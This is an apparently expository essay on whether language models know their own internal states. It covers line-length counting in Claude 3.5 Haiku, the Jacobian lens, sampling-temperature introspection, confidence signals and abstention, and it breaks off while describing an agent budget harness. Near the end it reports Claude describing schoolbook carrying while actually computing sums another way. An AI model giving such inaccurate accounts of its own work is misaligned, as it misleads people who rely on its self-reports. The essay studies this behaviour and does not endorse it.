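Court rulings, source code, old emails and scanned articles often have a maximum line width, and a new line begins wherever the next word would go past it. A model that predicts such text has to predict its line breaks too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42, so "fathers" starts a new line.

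Nothing in the text mentions the limit of 40, but a reader can work it out from the breaks. The first line shows that 34 characters fit and 42 do not. After four lines, only one width remains possible:

| Line ends with | Characters | Next word | Characters with next word | Widths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "our" | 34 | "fathers" | 42 | 34 to 41 |
| "continent," | 40 | "a" | 42 | 40 or 41 |
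| "and" | 39 | "dedicated" | 49 | 40 or 41 |
| "all" | 37 | "men" | 41 | 40 |

The fourth line also shows how accurate the count has to be, since "men" would exceed the limit by a single character.

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which carry no information about how many letters each token has, so it can't see the edge of the text as a person can. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, find the difference, and compare that with the length of its predicted next word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting breaks in the right places with high probability. They didn't establish how closely it follows the ideal inference in the table.

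### How the model represents the count

A linear probe on the activations after one of the first layers predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A probe's success doesn't show what form the information takes, and here the form turned out to be more complicated than a single number that rises with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten components of the activations that each respond to a range of counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases. The researchers compare these components to place cells, neurons in a mammal's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, they got 150 points on a curve that twists somewhat like a helix. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among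 the points.

A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish without making the numbers for high counts enormous. It also makes it easy to compare the count with the width. In a simplified version with two dimensions, we can represent a count $c$ by a point on a circle, at an angle of two degrees for each character:

$$p(c) = (\cos 2c^\circ,\ \sin 2c^\circ)$$

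We can represent the width $w$ by $p(w)$ in the same way. If we turn the count's point by 16 degrees, it moves to where the count would be eight characters later. Multiplying the two points' coordinates and adding the results gives

$$p(c+8) \cdot p(w) = \cos\big(2(w-c-8)^\circ\big)$$

This is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product $cw$ would rise steadily with the count and have no peak near the end of the line.

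The model makes this comparison with attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head transforms the activations, weights each earlier token by how well it matches the current one, and adds up their information in proportion to those weights. A line-break token carries the length of the line it ended. Certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it best matches that length when the line is nearly full, so they give the line break the most weight near the end of a line.

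A single head of this kind would not distinguish some distances. One such head responds in much the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. The model combines several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Other heads produce the count, starting with an estimate. One head in the first layer gives nearly all its weight to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line. A token has about four characters on average, so this indicates a count near 4 × 4 = 16. The head then spreads its weight over the most recent tokens, up to about eight. Once the line break gets no weight, at least 12 tokens have gone by, which indicates a count near 12 × 4 = 48. The head also adjusts its estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with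 an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the expected next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations. On real text, it ranked a position before a line break above a position without one about 91% of the time.

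### Changing the count

Changing the count in the model's activations also changes where it breaks the line. One test prompt stops 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, just before the word "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. The researchers replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for some other count $c$:

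$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this in three early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those tokens consistent. Changes within the curve's six dimensions were enough to change the prediction. When they removed the curve's main dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse before line breaks and barely changed elsewhere. So the model does use its count, mainly to predict line breaks.

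The count can also be wrong. Programmers use "@@" to mark positions in lists of changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting from the marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt, attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted a break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. Several of the pairs that disrupted the prediction, such as ">>" and "||", are also used in code.

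The count in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore meets all of Harding's conditions for representation. Sinii (2026), in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, reproduced part of the study on openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The results differ in some respect from Anthropic's, so other models may represent the count somewhat differently.

### The Jacobian lens

None of this shows whether the model could say how long the line is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the information that a model is ready to put into words, and applies it mainly to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

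The method asks what would happen to the model's later output if an activation were slightly different. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The researchers averaged it over many pairs of tokens in a thousand short passages:

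$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, $W_U$ turns them into a score for each token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

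In an invented example with two numbers per activation, let

$$h = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix}1\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first number in a final activation is the score for "blue" and the second is the score for "forty". Without the rescaling, the lens gives "forty" a score of 6 and "blue" a score of 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J$ and treats $h$ as a final activation, so it would score "blue" higher. The newer method uses $J$ to correct for the different forms the same content can take in different layers.

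The averaging matters because a change might make the model say "forty" in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. A change that makes "forty" more likely across many passages is better evidence that the activation represents forty in a form the model can express. The researchers call such content verbalizable. It resembles Block's notion of information poised for use in reasoning, action and speech.

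Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to the activations that a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of its variation. Recognisable content appears there only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

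### Exchanging one word for another

The researchers tested whether the model uses what they read with the lens by exchanging one word's vector for another's. Let $V$ hold the two vectors, let $c$ be the amount of each in the activation $h$, and let $\sigma$ exchange the two amounts. The new activation is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Everything that doesn't lie along the two vectors stays the same. In one example, when the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

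The researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the output, which partly explains why the vectors affect the model's reports. It explains less well why a word that never appears in the output should change the model's reasoning. The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. In a task where the model was prompted to think of an item and name it, swapping the inside parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside parts did so in only 5%, although they contained about 93% of the variation.

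### Forty-six characters

For the counting experiment, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages and gave it three tasks: to continue the text, to state the character count, and to give the first letter of the count. In each case they also exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every token. These are the results for one passage:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal output | After the exchange |
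|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right place | Line breaks at the same place |
| State the count | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

An exact substitution would have changed 46 to 66, so the answer of 65 was off by one. Across the eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly almost every time. The answers to both questions reliably followed the exchange, but the line breaks did not.

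The first-letter task tests whether the model can use the count flexibly. A model could have learned to print a number whenever someone asks for a length, as a talking thermometer plays a recording. To answer "F", it has to use the count in a further step without outputting it. The task is unusual enough that the model probably hasn't learned a separate rule for it. But every number from 40 to 59 begins with F, so the answer "F" is poor evidence that the count was accurate.

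The result for the line breaks confirms that they don't depend on number words in the J-space, but it adds little evidence. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model was continuing the text, so the exchange had almost nothing to change, and the absence of numbers had already suggested the same conclusion.

An experiment with languages is more informative because the relevant word was present in the lens during every task. Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For one Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer about the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the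 passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

So the word "Spanish" can be available to the model without guiding everything the model does in Spanish. However, the researchers made this exchange only over the tokens of the question, so when the model continued the passage, it could still draw on the unchanged activations for the Spanish text.

### What the lens can miss

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", the term for hiding instructions in a text that a model will read, appears as two separate words, and we have to recognise that they belong together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If it shows "46" and "characters", we still have to infer that 46 is the length of this line, which is what the model would have to represent to know the length.

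In another experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that used each of them in four ways. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't line up with the vectors for the number words.

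This makes it harder to interpret the absence of numbers during line-breaking. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its count as a position on a curve, and a lens that detects tokens might miss that count even if many parts of the model could use it. The lens does show some numbers well, such as when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and 21, 42 and 49 appeared in successively later layers. But when researchers instructed Opus 4.5 to keep track of a line's width silently, the leading number in the lens was right only 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how they worded the instruction.

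### Is it a workspace?

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the study before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory behind the levels C1 and C2, call the study a landmark. They think the J-space meets the requirement for C1 because the model can use the same content for many purposes. They also see early signs of C2, such as "damn" appearing in the lens when the model failed to suppress a thought as instructed.

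They also pointed out differences from the brain. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, whereas the J-space seems to hold about 25. Later analyses suggested that many of the 25 are different words for the same idea, and that the model holds only about six unrelated ideas at once. The brain keeps information active by passing signals back and forth between areas, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The model also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its parameters.

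Some of the tests they proposed examine what the model needs the J-space for. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. In another test, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country this implied or a different one. When the researchers removed the implied country from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name it when asked to, but failed to avoid it about five times as often when asked for a different country. Avoiding the implied country requires using information without stating it, which a talking thermometer cannot do.

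Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, in which current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry those contents to the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream works as global workspace theory describes, connecting specialised modules that otherwise work separately. They find the evidence for the weakest claim strong and the evidence for a single stream suggestive but inconclusive. They would expect the J-lens to pick out influential representations, so the wide influence of its vectors doesn't show that they form a single stream.

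A model could know a count that it can report and reason with, even if it has no unified workspace. But the lack of one would matter if it kept the model from combining the count with other information. Suppose we tell the model that a label holds 50 characters and ask whether a line of 46 would still fit with two exclamation marks added. A model with separate mechanisms for counting and for reasoning about labels might state the count correctly but fail to use it to answer the question.

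Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available parameters, so at least those findings are not peculiar to Claude. None of the commentaries settles whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to dissolve once we understand how conscious information is processed, whereas Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.

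### One count or two?

Dehaene and Naccache describe the counting experiment as a case of "the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". This could mean that the model puts into words the count it already has for breaking lines, or that it counts the characters again when someone asks for the length. Both answers would concern the same quantity, but only the first would come from the internal state used for breaking lines.

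We can't tell from the experiment which is right. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They swapped the numbers only after the count had entered it, so the result shows what the model does with the count but not where the count came from. The detailed account of line-breaking also comes from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in that model, a reported length may have several sources, because the attention heads that measure the current line are partly different from those that measure finished lines.

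The experiments with "@@" on Claude 3.5 Haiku give some indirect evidence for a shared source. When Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model to compare the lengths of two lines, inserting "@@" misled it, just as it had disturbed the model's line breaks. But if the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, the model picked the other line as the shorter one, as we would expect if it had counted from the "@@".

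Dehaene and Naccache mention experiments in which a visual illusion affected what people said about an object's size but not necessarily how they reached for it. This suggests that speech and movement draw on partly separate estimates. If one illusion affects both, a common source is more likely, though in the language model two separate counts could also make the same mistake if both treated "@@" as the beginning of a line.

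A direct test would combine the two studies. We could ask a model how long the current line is and, in its early layers, replace the state for 42 characters with the state for 60, as in the aluminium experiment. If the reported count also changed to about 60, the model would be getting its answer from the state that controls line breaks. If the count stayed at 42, the model would be counting separately. The result might well depend on the model. Most of the J-space results are for Sonnet 4.5, with the main ones repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and a few analyses on Opus 4.6. Newer models may count in other ways.

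### Already known or found out?

Whether there is one count or two affects what we should say the model knows before anyone asks it for the length. A woman writing a birthday card starts a new line when she sees that the next word won't fit. If someone asks how many letters she has written on the line, she can count them and answer correctly, but she didn't know the number until she counted. If Sonnet 4.5 also counts the characters afresh when asked, it finds out the length only then, much as Stich thought the men in Hess's experiment would form a new belief when asked about a woman's pupils.

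If the answer comes from the state that controls line breaks, there is a stronger case that the model knew the count before it was asked. The count's absence from the J-space wouldn't weaken that case, since a person can know something without thinking about it. It would be enough for the model to have stored the count all along and to use it when asked.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the unreported count to the visual information behind a blindsight patient's guesses. The comparison fits when the model is only continuing the text, because the count affects what it writes without being in a form it can report. But a patient with blindsight can't make the information available by deciding to attend to it, whereas Sonnet 4.5 makes a count available when the task requires one.

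While a model is only continuing a text, "it knows that the line has 46 characters" is therefore hard to defend as a literal statement, unless the count it reports when asked turns out to come from the same internal state that it uses to break the line. That state does one specialised job, like the reading in the governor, though the mechanism is far more elaborate. The literal statement is much more plausible after someone asks for the length, because the count is then usually correct and the model can state it or use it to work out something else. Philosophers who think belief requires more than this kind of use will still disagree.

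The counting experiments don't test whether the model can correct its errors. We could give a model a line containing "@@", let it report the wrong length, and then point out that the two signs are ordinary characters in the line. A person would count again and also move the line break if necessary. If the model corrected its answer but still broke the line in the wrong place, it would have changed its report of the length but not the state that controls where the line ends.

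## A language model asked about its own sampling temperature and confidence

People ask chatbots about themselves, for instance how random their answers are or how sure they are of a date. The first question has an exact answer, a number called the sampling temperature, but a language model has no sensor for it like the one a computer has for heat. But when the question is how sure it is, the model's activations may well contain an estimate of whether its answer is right.

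### A setting outside the network

The network gives every possible next token a score, and a separate step turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token accordingly. The sampling temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a token with score $z_i$ has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

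Suppose that there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Score | Probability at $T = 0.5$ | At $T = 1$ | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a low temperature the model nearly always produces the highest-scoring token, and at a high temperature it produces unlikely tokens more often.

The scores are 2, 1 and 0 in all three columns because the program applies $T$ only after the network has computed them. When the model produces the first token of an answer, nothing in its activations depends on $T$. The temperature then affects which tokens the program picks, and the network reads those tokens before it scores the next one. Unless the prompt states the temperature, the model can learn it only from text it has already produced. As with the location of Cairo, the activations can't carry more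 information about the temperature than the text does.

An outsider can also estimate the temperature from the same text. Mikhaylovskiy (2026) does this in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* by finding the temperature that makes a finished text most probable, given some language model's scores. Suppose that a text has ten tokens, that the three scores above applied each time, and that the model produced the top token nine times and the second one once. The probability of that text is about 0.032 at $T = 0.5$, 0.006 at $T = 1$ and 0.0007 at $T = 2$, so 0.5 is the best of the three estimates. The method even works on text that people wrote. For most of the collections he measured, the estimate was close to 1, with Python code at 0.9 and jokes at 1.1.

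The model that wrote the text has one advantage over a reader, because the estimate depends on the model's own scores. A reader without a copy of the network has to guess those scores or use another model's.

### Two sentences about elephants

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately "lightweight" definition of introspection. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The definition doesn't require any special access, and it suits accounts of human introspection on which we work out what is in our own minds much as we work out what is in other people's.

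Comșa and Shanahan apply it to two cases. In the first, a Gemini model from Google wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read anything aloud. They conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing, and they don't count the description as introspection.

In the second case, Gemini Pro 1.0 was asked directly to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. It was then asked to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At $T = 0.5$ it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At $T = 1.5$ it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

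The temperature affected the style of the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, presumably without any conscious experience. They add that the model's judgement isn't always accurate, and that they wanted to clarify a concept rather than measure how well models do.

### Song and colleagues' reply

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps, then wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected.

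One proposed definition of introspection is a process that gives a system information about its own internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters for a quantity like the sampling temperature $T$, because a third party with the text, a copy of the network and unlimited computing could recover anything that the model could. The model's only possible advantage is that it might need less computation to do so.

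The first experiment tested whether models respond to the temperature or only to the style of the sentence. It used two models from OpenAI and two from Google, all current in mid-2025, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) that was factual, "crazy" or in no specified style, then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the temperature. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

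In the second experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether models judge their own temperature better than that of other models. They used the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and compared three conditions. In the first, the model that wrote the sentence judged its own temperature as part of the same answer. In the other two, either the same model or a different one saw the prompt and the sentence afterwards and judged the temperature of the model that had produced it. Models did no better at judging themselves than at judging other models.

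None of the conditions beat guessing, though, which weakens the comparison. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but Song and colleagues report that neither the insider nor the outsider could. If the task was too hard in every condition, a small advantage for the insider might not have shown up. The first experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that models can report their temperature, because it identifies what they were responding to instead.

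### Knowing as an outsider would

Suppose a newer model infers $T$ from its own text and gets it right 95% of the time, exactly as often as another model reading the same text. By Song and colleagues' definition, the newer model doesn't introspect, but it could still know its temperature. Knowledge about oneself can come from evidence that is also available to others. The man with the thermometer knows that he has a fever, and most of us learned our blood type from a laboratory. Similarly, the computer in the earlier example calculated its own heat from its power use and the temperature of the room.

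The simpler problem with the models that Song and colleagues tested is that their reports aren't reliable. A model that answers "HIGH" after every crazy sentence is right whenever the temperature happens to be high, just as a sensor stuck at 71 °C is right whenever the processor is at 71 °C. If Gemini Pro 1.0 was also relying on style, its two correct answers about elephants were closer to luck than to knowledge.

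For some other quantities, a model might have access that an outsider lacks. Aoki and colleagues define this strictly to mean that the model can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the input and output texts can't. They tested whether models could control such a quantity. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while maximising a score, without being told that the score came from a probe on its activations. Since the text never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing its internal state. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent.

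Reporting a hidden state may be easier than controlling one. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a 2025 study by Lindsey demonstrated privileged access in models that could report concepts a researcher had injected into their activations. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether language models have such access.

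### Signals of being right

Confidence, in this research, is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. A good estimate has two separate virtues. It should be *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are right. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence, $n_b$ in each, and compute the expected calibration error:

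$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

It should also *discriminate*, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it averages 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random.

A model's stated confidence can discriminate between its right and wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that predicts events and states a probability for its answer. The stated confidence and a probe on the model's activations discriminated equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. But when its stated confidence was 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044,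 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

So the activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but it's less clear that this information is specifically about the model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B each to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly. Their accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%, respectively, and each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own. The predictions seem to have mostly reflected how hard the questions were.

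Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest a reason why a private signal might not show up in such tests. If two models tend to miss the same questions, a probe on one model's activations can predict the other's success fairly well. Pairs of the three models they compared were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions, a probe on a model's own activations now predicted its success about 5% better than a probe on another model's. On the mathematical ones, there was still no advantage. The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving facts from its memory.

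### Recall and truth

One weakness of a signal that comes from retrieval is that a model can retrieve something false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error. A model asked where an obscure person was born may give a city that has no connection with her name. It may also answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, because his name and the city's often occur together, although he was born in Honolulu.

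To tell the errors apart, the researchers blocked the network's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 questions, and 16% of those errors were associated.

Existing methods for detecting errors from internal signals worked well on unassociated errors, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, so the worst of them did no better than guessing. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong and answer those it would get right. After training, it declined 82% of the time for unassociated errors but only 33% for associated ones. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something,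 rather than whether what it recalls is true.

The researchers acknowledge that part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers results from how they sorted the errors. But other interventions, on the activations for the name itself and for the last token, gave the same result.

Recall is still a useful sign of truth, because a model that recalls nothing about a person will rarely be right about her. Recall is misleading mostly for well-known subjects. In the study, 14% of answers about the most popular subjects were associated errors, compared with 1% for the least popular. People have the same trouble with familiar falsehoods. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia may feel no different from someone who is sure that Paris is the capital of France.

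### What stated confidence reads

When a chatbot says it is "almost certain", the phrase might come from an internal signal or from a fresh judgment of the answer, which another model could also make. The same question arose with the reported character count. Researchers have tried to find out directly where statements of confidence come from.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions together with its own answers and then asked for its confidence. They focused on the model's activations at the line break immediately after the answer. These activations can't depend on the later request for a rating, because a language model can't look ahead in the text. If they already represent the model's confidence, the model computed it without being asked.

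The researchers averaged the activations for high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for low-confidence answers, and added the difference to the activation at the line break. This technique, called *steering*, raised the model's stated confidence. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it, and steering at the next token had no effect.

They then replaced the activation at the line break in a question where the model had stated high confidence with the one from a question where it had stated low confidence. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions caused much less change, so the activation carried some information about confidence and not just the content of the other answer.

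Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, stopping the last token before the rating from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many. The model evidently based much of its rating on a state it had stored earlier. That state also contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

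This is good evidence that stated confidence depends on an internal signal, at least when the model doesn't write out its reasoning first, but that signal may not be the best one available. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe for a model's accuracy and another for its stated confidence. Both worked, but the two directions were almost perpendicular, so one could change without the other changing. The result is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in such a large space would be nearly perpendicular too. It still rules out the possibility that a single quantity serves as both.

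A model that outputs "93%" might therefore be right or wrong about how confident it is, and separately about how likely its answer is to be correct. The forecasting model could have reported its internal signal accurately but been wrong about its chances of being correct, just as a woman can truthfully say she is sure and be mistaken.

### From confidence to action

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models also act on such signals. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a thousand difficult questions with four options each, and measured its confidence as the calibrated probability of the option it chose. They then repeated the questions and added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 64% to 69%.

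The model's earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could change, abstained 66.5% of the time when steered to the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% of the time when steered to the high-confidence extreme.

The steering result is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers found the confidence direction by contrasting questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent choosing the fifth option, which is to abstain. Steering along it would then change how often the model abstains, whether or not the model uses its confidence.

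A later part of the study gives better evidence of flexible use. The researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their earlier confidence still predicted which questions they would answer. To do this, a model has to combine its confidence with a number it has just been given. GPT-4o did this crudely. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it still abstained about half the time. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original wording of the instruction, and the researchers had to try twenty paraphrases to find one that worked well.

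Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at predicting which answers were right. Beyond these two measures, the researchers found no sign of correctness in Gemma's activations that affected abstention. So whether the models abstained depended on their confidence, even when it was misplaced.

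When a model declines to answer a question about an obscure person and also gives a low confidence rating, "It knows that it isn't sure" is a fairly good candidate for literal truth. An internal state tracks the model's uncertainty, the rating depends on that state, and the model can use it to follow a rule that somebody has just made up. "It knows how likely it is to be right" is harder to defend, because this internal signal is least reliable when the model recalls something familiar but false.

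### How a model says it added

A model can also get an answer right but be wrong about how it got there. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum, and at the same time another works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

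When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. If so, the explanation comes from human writing, as does Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud. The model's explanation isn't introspective even on Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, because it is inaccurate and the computation it is supposed to describe didn't produce it.

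The model may still know that 36 plus 59 is 95, just as people can recognise a face but often can't say how. But it doesn't know how it got the answer, and its fluent explanation makes this easy to miss.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more helpful for predicting what they would do in other cases. But a false explanation can also predict behaviour well. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly expect it to answer 85 when asked for 47 plus 38, because Claude's actual method, which uses a rough estimate, gives the same answer. The two explanations predict different answers only when the model makes a mistake. Forgetting to carry the 1 would give 75, whereas a rough estimate that was too high could give 95.

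## An agent with a limited budget

A model's confidence in an answer depends on its own activations, but an agent's remaining budget depends on a record that another program keeps. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, such an agent has two parts: a language model and a *harness*, the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and calls it again with the results. Budgets come in tokens, time or money. If an agent has a budget of $B$ tokens, has spent $C$ of them, and needs another $R$ to finish, it can finish only if

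$$R \le B - C$$

The right-hand side is the balance, which a program can work out by subtraction, while the left-hand side is a forecast that isn't recorded in any ledger. An agent can know one without the other, as a shopper can know exactly how much cash she has but not what the groceries will cost.

### A counter that the model never sees

In the simplest arrangement, the harness counts tokens and stops the agent when they run out. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested this with an agent that repairs faulty Python functions. Their harness refused to call the model again whenever

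$$C + \hat{c} + 512 > B$$

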